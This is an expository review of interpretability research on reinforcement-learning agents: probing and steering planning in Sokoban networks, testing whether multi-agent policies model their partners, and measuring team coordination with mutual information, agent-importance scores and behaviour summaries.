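The best evidence that a policy trained only on reward can form a plan comes from Sokoban, a single-player puzzle. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies DRC(3,3), a deep repeated ConvLSTM network. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is a grid, and each square of the grid updates its values from its own contents and those of its neighbours. The network has three of these layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

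Bush and colleagues chose two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could only assign them after an episode ended.

The memory's grid layout makes probing much easier. A probe for one square takes that square's 32 numbers and scores five classes, which requires 160 weights. The same probe works for every square, so each board supplies 64 training examples. If the memory had the same size but no spatial layout, a linear probe for all 64 squares would take 2,048 inputs and produce 320 scores, which would require about 655,000 weights. With the grid, a researcher also knows which numbers to change to alter the plan for a particular square.

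The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others with different levels. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw observation. Giving the memory probes the surrounding 3×3 squares hardly helped, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. The raw-observation baseline is weak, however, because it uses only one square or its immediate surroundings, while each square's memory can already combine information from across the board.

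When the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, the predictions improved with every pass through the network, although the board did not change. The network was evidently still computing its route.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent follows these predictions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the memory of squares along the short route, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. They tested 200 levels of each type, all rotated or reflected versions of 25 designs:

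| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random vectors of similar length, but the random vectors still redirected the agent in about 30% of cases. Their standard deviations were more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked often. A strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

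In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels that were not designed for the test. They trained their own DRC(3,3), whose board is 10×10 because it includes the outer walls. Their probes read all three layers at once. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

They also used a more precise intervention. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

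$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If $p = (3, 4)$, the current score is 5 and $\alpha$ is 30, the program adds (3, 4) to $h$, which raises the score by $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, to 30. If the score is already above 30, the program adds nothing.

The results show how far apart prediction and use can be:

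| Probe | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure is more lenient, counting a success if any of the three other directions works without getting the box obviously stuck. Even so, the probe for the next box had almost no effect on behaviour, although its F1 was higher than that of the probe for the agent's direction.

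Taufeeque and colleagues' agent-direction probe had little effect, but Bush and colleagues steered the agent with a similar probe in over 90% of their levels. Bush and colleagues changed many squares, repeated the change at every step and used levels with a good alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box currently was, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan as soon as they stopped intervening.

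### From probes to individual channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual *channels* in the memory of the DRC(3,3) trained for the 2024 study. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square, so it forms a map of the board. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store routes, and they could read these *path channels* without a probe. For example, if a "down" channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box on that square down.

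To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier timesteps, while letting the network recompute their values from the current observation. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but this explains only part of the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

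They also changed individual channels directly to make the agent take a different action:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe direction, from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe direction, from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is convincing for the agent's movements but less so for boxes, where the probe was nearly as good as the channels and the margins of error, about two points on each result, overlap. The agent's own path channels matter only when it is not pushing a box, which helps explain why they have less effect.

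With the channels identified, the weights between them show how the network builds a route:

1. The first layers mark a few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these marks by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

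Two interventions on the weights support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active in a level with two equal solutions. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

The 2024 study found no evidence that the network compares several plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does no such search. The competition between routes in the fourth step, however, is a simple comparison between plans. The network does not seem to count moves explicitly, and a shorter route tends to win because its two ends meet sooner.

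The same mechanisms appear in four more separately trained networks. These results all come from one puzzle in which nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues report similar planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Where a partner is going

A probe's label is harder to interpret when it depends on another agent's future actions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes a driving policy for predictions about surrounding vehicles as well as for the car's own plan. A probe may successfully predict another car's turn because the policy has inferred the other driver's intention, or because that car is already turning.

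In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied three agents that have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network has no memory and receives 14 numbers, including the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. The agents learned with MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics receive every agent's observation and action during training. The researchers used a linear probe at each of the 25 timesteps to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end.

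At first the agents strongly favored particular landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 went to the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its choice almost perfectly without using any information from the network. Matiisen and colleagues therefore used agents trained in a random order that changed every episode. The probe on the first hidden layer was then right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It outperformed probes on the observations and the second hidden layer, while probes on the agent's actions did no better than chance.

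However, 33% is too low a baseline for chance. If all three agents cover different landmarks and the hidden layer encodes the agent's own target, a probe can be right half the time by guessing between the other two. The comparison with raw observations also has an alternative explanation. The hidden layer turns 14 inputs into 128 nonlinear combinations, and these may let a linear probe decode which landmark a partner is closest to even if the layer's weights are random. An untrained network would have been a good control.

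The agents with habits also show that a high probe score is weak evidence of adaptation. Matiisen and colleagues put a trained agent with two new partners that always went to fixed landmarks. Agent 3's team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the partners left the third one free, but in only 5% and 2% when they left one of the other two free. The probes had scored unusually well on these agents, even though the agents could not respond to a partner with a different goal.

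### Three corridors and a failed intervention

Cao's blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) describes a small, non-peer-reviewed experiment that applies the Sokoban method to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a 9×7 grid and must reach goals at the end of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and they receive a penalty if they enter the same corridor together. Both use a modified DRC(3,3) with shared weights.

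Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict the partner's corridor. At the start of an episode, the macro F1 was 0.344, about the same as guessing. By step five it rose to 0.903. Cao then added the probe's vector for a different corridor to the agent's memory during play. This slightly shifted the action probabilities at that moment, but the agent did not change its route. Only the vector for the right corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

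Cao thinks that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but that the policy does not use. This may be right, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The agent can see its partner, so the next observation may have corrected the false information. The agent also has its own goal to reach, so the partner's corridor should matter mainly when the two might collide. Even then, an agent that uses the information might only wait a moment instead of choosing another route.

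The partner's visible position also makes the F1 of 0.903 hard to interpret. After five steps, the partner may already be in its corridor or right in front of it, so the probe could succeed even if the memory held only the partner's current position. A probe on the raw observations would show how much of the score this explains, but Cao does not report one. Another test would hide the partner after its first few steps. If the probe still worked several steps later, the agent's memory must have kept some information about where the partner was going.

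Cao also names the shared weights as a confound and plans to train the agents separately. Shared weights cannot carry the partner's secret goal from one copy to the other, because each copy has its own input and memory. The score at step zero also suggests no such leak occurred. But both copies learn the same way of walking to a goal, so the network may recognise a partner's goal only when the partner moves as it would. A test with separately trained partners could reveal this.

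The method was even harder to apply in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The networks Cao used there compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers with no spatial layout. Adding a probe's vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but it was unclear which dish the vector represented or who was supposed to be holding it. The vector may simply have disrupted the policy.

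### How fast a partner works

A partner's skill is a better target for probing because it cannot be read off the partner's position at one moment. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, also used Overcooked. Their agent has a recurrent layer with 128 units. It learns from rewards for delivered soups and, early in training, for putting onions in the pot and cooking the soup. Its partners differ in how many timesteps they have to wait between actions, and this wait is set separately for preparing ingredients and for serving. At every timestep, the agent can also tell its partner which of the two tasks to work on.

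They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden states, averaged from the start of the episode. They compared three agents:

| Agent | Trained with | Controls the partner's task? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Many partners | Yes | Highest |
| Single-partner version | One fixed partner | Yes | Middle |
| Non-influential version | Many partners | No | Lowest |

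At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can act on the information.

The single-partner version never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet its memory contained more about their speed than the memory of the non-influential agent, which had met many partners. Some of this information must therefore end up in a recurrent memory without any pressure to model partners. The probes could also be detecting the instructions the agent gave. If the agent has learned to give each partner the task that partner does faster, a record of these instructions reveals a lot about the partner's speed. Giving the instructions at random while collecting the hidden states would remove this clue.

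The probes were tested on new episodes, but the partners in those episodes also appeared in the probes' training data. A stricter test would exclude some partners from the training data entirely and test the probes on them.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they adapt. The full version delivered more soup than either the single-partner version or a network without memory, and its partners spent more time on the tasks they were good at. The partner speeds in this test differed from those in training except for two values that appear in both sets, so a few partners may not have been new. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reversed the division of work.

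They also trained "blind" agents that could observe only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. With new partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. An agent can evidently adapt to a partner it cannot see. It may not need to estimate the partner's speed to do so, because a rule such as "if ingredients keep running out, prepare more" would produce some of the same behaviour.

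*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses an Overcooked agent that also predicts the next state of the kitchen. The paper infers the partner's expected action from the partner's predicted position, and uses the accuracy as a proxy for how well the agent models its partner. This avoids training a probe afterwards, but a correct prediction could still have no effect on the agent's own choice of action.

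Intervening on the agent's hidden state would be more informative. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting an episode with the hidden state from the end of an earlier one to see whether the agent adapts faster to a partner it has already met. Researchers could also test whether the agent uses its estimate of the partner's speed by giving it the hidden state from an episode with a fast server and pairing it with a slow server. If it then immediately told the new partner to serve, while an agent with an empty hidden state did not, the stored information would have caused the choice.

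## Testing whether a team's actions are coordinated

Finding a partner's destination in one agent's memory with a probe does not show that the team coordinates. Researchers can study coordination without examining the networks' internal computation, either by analysing records of what the agents observed and did or by changing one agent's actions and measuring the effect on the reward.

### Mutual information between actions

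*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much one agent's action reveals about another's:

$$I(A_1; A_2) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} P(a_1, a_2) \log_2 \frac{P(a_1, a_2)}{P(a_1)\,P(a_2)}$$

It is zero if the actions are independent. For two agents, it equals the total correlation.

Suppose two units guard separate gates and cannot see each other. An alarm that both can hear sounds half the time. Each unit independently retreats with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.1 if it doesn't:

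| | Both retreat | One retreats | Both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| No alarm | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| All timesteps | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Overall, the units choose the same action 82% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated coin flips. The mutual information between their actions is 0.32 bits, although neither unit responds to the other. Within each of the first two rows, the choices are independent (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so the *conditional* mutual information $I(A_1; A_2 \mid O_1, O_2)$, which compares only timesteps with the same observations, is zero.

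This problem also affects training methods. *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020) rewards agents for mutual information between their actions. It lists as a major limitation the difficulty of separating information about agents from information about the environment.

Leaving out the observations can also hide a real response. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a game whose payoffs change at random every round. One agent truthfully announces its action, and the other chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many rounds each announcement is followed by each of the two replies equally often. The mutual information between announcement and reply is therefore zero, even though the second agent uses every message.

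A team can also coordinate perfectly with no mutual information between its units' actions. If the first unit at the fork always goes left and the second always goes right, they never collide, but because neither action varies, observing one gives no information about the other.

Conditioning removes only the shared causes that the researcher includes. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two agents a common random number, which correlates their actions even when the state is fixed. Shared memories can also correlate actions. If both units remember the alarm after it stops, their current observations no longer explain why both retreat.

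Some measures compare actions at different times. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the mutual information between one agent's action and a teammate's action one timestep later, after the teammate has seen the first agent move. But an alarm that lasts for two timesteps would raise this measure too.

Intervening on the messages is a more direct test. Lowe and colleagues keep an agent's observation fixed, change the message it receives and measure how its action probabilities change. They also trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the receiver. A record of these agents' messages and actions alone would have suggested that they were communicating.

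### Six tests on 37 tasks

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) asked whether popular benchmarks require agents to remember past observations and coordinate based on local information. They trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, using both recurrent networks and feed-forward networks, which have no memory. They trained each version ten times, without sharing parameters between agents.

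They then applied six tests to the trained policies. In the table, $O_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, $H_i$ its history or recurrent memory, and $\tau_i$ its past observations and actions:

| Test | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | Return of the recurrent policy minus return of the feed-forward policy |
| History–action relevance | $I(H_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ |
| Observation–action relevance | $I(O_i; A_i)$ |
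| Private information flow | $I(\tau_i, O_i; A_j \mid \tau_j, O_j)$ |
| Action–action coupling | $I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ |
| Directed action information | $I(\tau_i; A_j \mid \tau_j)$, averaged over the episode |

Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty it could explain, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They count a property as present if its value exceeds the average they get after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode. For memory, they also require a statistically significant gain in return.

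The tasks come from particle games on a plane (MPE), a StarCraft-like battle game (SMAX), simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents (MaBrax), the card game Hanabi and two versions of Overcooked. These are the numbers of tasks with each property:

| Environment | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Actions coupled in the same timestep | Past of one agent predicts another |
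|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

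Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires the reasoning the benchmarks are meant to test. Their evidence on memory is the most reliable because it is based on returns. But 16 of the 21 tasks where memory did not help are Overcooked kitchens, and agents in the first version of Overcooked can see everything. Memory helped on all 12 StarCraft-like maps. Tessera and colleagues say that the algorithms failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, so that result is weak evidence of what the game requires.

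#### A problem with the information measures

Feed-forward networks provide a check on the other tests. They form a product policy that uses only the current observations, so the true values of history–action relevance, private information flow and action–action coupling are all zero.

Feed-forward policies have no memory, but their estimated history–action relevance was between 0.10 and 0.17 in the five Overcooked V1 kitchens. In four of the five, it was higher than that of the recurrent policies, which have a memory. Tessera and colleagues report that every task shows some dependence on history, but the estimates cannot establish this, because the estimator gives values this high for networks without memory.

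The error probably arises because the estimators group observations that are similar but not identical. Small differences within a group can then have the same effect as the unrecorded alarm. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between each agent's actions and its own observations. A better comparison would draw new actions from each agent's own policy at the recorded inputs.

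Private information flow should be zero even for recurrent policies, because an agent's past and current observation already determine its action probabilities. The measured rise from one Overcooked V1 kitchen to nine V2 kitchens must therefore come from imperfect estimation, although Tessera and colleagues present it as validation of the measure. Action–action coupling can be above zero in recurrent policies, because the agents' memories can be related. But in Overcooked V1 it was only 0.01 to 0.02, and the estimates were just as high for feed-forward policies, whose true value is zero.

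Directed action information can also be above zero when agents have no memory, because it leaves out the second agent's current observation. One agent's move can change what the other sees next, and so what it does. However, if an enemy comes into the first agent's view just before it comes into the second's, the first agent's past actions predict the second's retreat even if the second ignores its teammate. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect statistical dependence rather than causes.

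Their comparison of three MPE tasks is easier to interpret because they know what each agent can observe. The speaker-and-listener game, where messages consist of three numbers, had the largest gain from memory (14.84 points) and the highest directed action information. In another task, agents receive goal information through a wider channel at every timestep, so the policies relied less on history.

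### Choosing a task that needs coordination

None of the six tests removes coordination and measures how much worse the team performs, so the results show how the trained policies behave but not whether the tasks require coordination.

Finding the mechanism of coordination inside a network requires a task in which the units need to coordinate. Suppose two units reach a fork where both corridors are wide enough for two. Every joint action would earn 1, so training would not reward either unit for using its partner's position. A probe might still decode that position from a unit's memory, because the unit can see its partner, but changing the memory would not affect the unit's route. The probe result would not show that the units coordinate, and the lack of effect on the route would not show that such networks are unable to.

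A task may also require compatible actions without requiring any coordination during play. If two units must take different corridors, training can settle on a fixed convention in which the first goes left and the second goes right. The units then follow a convention stored in their weights without responding to each other, so a researcher has no such response to trace. A better task varies the partner's behavior between episodes and makes the best action depend on that behavior. Before looking inside the network, a researcher can check the task by hiding the partner or replacing it with one that prefers the other corridor. If the return stays the same, the task is a poor choice for studying coordination.

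### Randomising one agent's actions

An *agent-importance* score measures how much reward a team loses when one agent's action is replaced with a random one. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMAI, a method for scoring every agent at every timestep. Testing all the combinations would take too many games, so EMAI trains a second team to choose which agents to randomise. The second team earns a bonus for each agent it randomises but must keep the original team's return almost unchanged, so it learns not to randomise important agents.

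To test the scores, Chen and colleagues randomised the actions of the highest-scoring agent at each timestep and divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance. A ratio of 1 means the scores are no better than chance at picking the agent. Across seven StarCraft, football and particle tasks, EMAI's ratio ranged from 1.22 to 4.34 and was higher than those of three other methods on every task. In the StarCraft battle with 27 marines against 30, its ratio was 1.60, while the others' were between 0.74 and 1.12.

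This test favours EMAI because it repeats the operation that EMAI trained on. A more independent test added noise to the chosen agent's observations. With 27 marines, the noise lowered the team's reward by 1.41 when EMAI chose the agent and by at most 0.48 when another method did. In a study with 36 people, 75% thought EMAI's explanations matched their intuition better than the alternatives, and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy.

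The measure shows whose actions the team's reward depends on at a given moment, but it does not show that the agents coordinate. If two units each earn 1 by choosing a good option and lose 1 by choosing a bad one, randomising either unit's choice lowers the team's reward by 1 on average, even though the units work separately. The measure can also make redundant agents look unimportant. If either of two units could finish off an enemy alone, randomising one unit's actions may not reduce the team's reward.

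Randomising two agents together would reveal more than randomising each alone. If the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses, the value of one agent's action depends on the other's. The units that work separately lose 1 if one acts at random and 2 if both do. At the fork, a pair that always goes (left, right) loses 0.5 whether one unit or both act at random.

Importance scores don't show how the network chose the action or what information it used. They cannot distinguish an agent that watches its teammates from one that follows a fixed routine, whereas an influence matrix from patching can.

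### Models of joint and individual behaviour

Randomising actions requires control of the game. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, work only from recordings of states and actions, without rewards or access to the policies. Their model summarises each recording with one vector $z$ for the team's behaviour and one vector $z_i$ for each agent's. It assumes that the joint policy has the form

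$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \int p(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid z)\, \pi_i(a_i \mid s, z_i)\; dz\, dz_1 \cdots dz_n$$

Once each agent's vector is fixed, the agents choose independently, but the team vector $z$ can link their behaviour, as a shared random signal would. The model learns to reproduce the recorded actions while keeping each agent's vector close to what $z$ predicts. Recordings with similar vectors then form clusters.

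In one game, two agents each walk to region A or B. They earn a reward if both enter a region and at least one chooses A. Each agent's recordings formed two clusters, which could combine in four ways, but the team's recordings formed only three clusters, one for each rewarded combination. The model had therefore captured how the agents' choices were coordinated.

However, the recordings came from 50 separate training runs. If one run always ends at (A, B) and another at (B, A), the clusters appear even when no agent responds to its partner. The clusters show which solutions the learning algorithm finds, rather than how a team settles on one during play.

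To check what the team vectors contain, Omidshafiei and colleagues used them to sort recordings of another game into five equally large classes, both by how far apart the agents ended up and by total return. The accuracy was 54% for distance and 61% for return, compared with 20% for guessing. They also mixed recordings from four stages of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, and the clusters corresponded well to human labels such as "fort building" and "ramp defence".

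The method shows which patterns of behaviour occur and which individual behaviours go together. Its vectors come from a separate model, so they cannot show whether the original policies represent "fort building" or produce it through many local reactions.

### Concepts that a researcher can change

A *concept bottleneck policy* is interpretable by design because the network first estimates quantities with fixed meanings, such as a teammate's position, and then chooses its action from these estimates. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* uses such policies to determine whether a team coordinates, which information about teammates it relies on, and whether some agents contribute little.

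A researcher can test for coordination by changing a concept, such as an agent's estimate of its partner's position, while the agents play. Suppose an agent at a fork estimates that its partner is entering the left corridor. If changing the estimate to "right" makes the agent go left, it is responding to its partner's position. If changing every estimate about the partner has no effect on the return, the team is succeeding without that information.

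Unlike records of actions, this shows which named facts about teammates the policy uses. It does not show how the network computes the estimates or how the later layers combine them. The estimates can also carry unintended information, for example if small differences in an estimated position encode something else. A result about a bottleneck policy may not apply to an ordinary network trained on the same task, because the ordinary network can use other information.

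### Summaries of who did what, and in which order

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a team's behaviour for human operators. Their method turns one episode into a *Hasse diagram*, a graph of tasks with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones:

1. The program extracts the sequence of tasks that each agent completed.
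2. It creates one node per task and labels it with every agent that took part.
3. It draws an arrow between consecutive tasks of the same agent.
4. It deletes arrows that a longer path already implies.

If robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 treats a victim, and the two then lift rubble together, arrows lead from the "fire" and "victim" nodes to the "rubble" node, which carries both robots' labels. No path connects "fire" and "victim", so their order is unknown. When a user asks when the robots lift rubble, the program searches for conditions that separate the relevant nodes from the others. It uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those whose order is unknown.

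For nine agents with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, while a competing method produced graphs with 534. The comparison favors the diagrams because each covers one episode, while the competing graphs cover 100, and all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, an answer to a "when" question listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which would be of little use to an operator.

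The summaries helped people in smaller examples. Twenty participants saw tables and ordering rules derived from the diagrams, along with the three most frequent plans. They answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the competing method. In a second study with 21 people, answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions also led to significantly more correct predictions. Participants rated these answers higher on all seven measures of quality, but rated the summaries higher only for completeness.

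The diagrams show which agents work together and in what order they complete tasks. The stated conditions come from patterns in the episodes, so they may not be what the agents' choices depend on. If the fire is always closer than the rubble, the robots will reach it first, and the program may report that they must put it out before lifting the rubble. To find out whether the policy's choices depend on the fire at all, a researcher would have to remove the fire and see whether the robots still go to the rubble.
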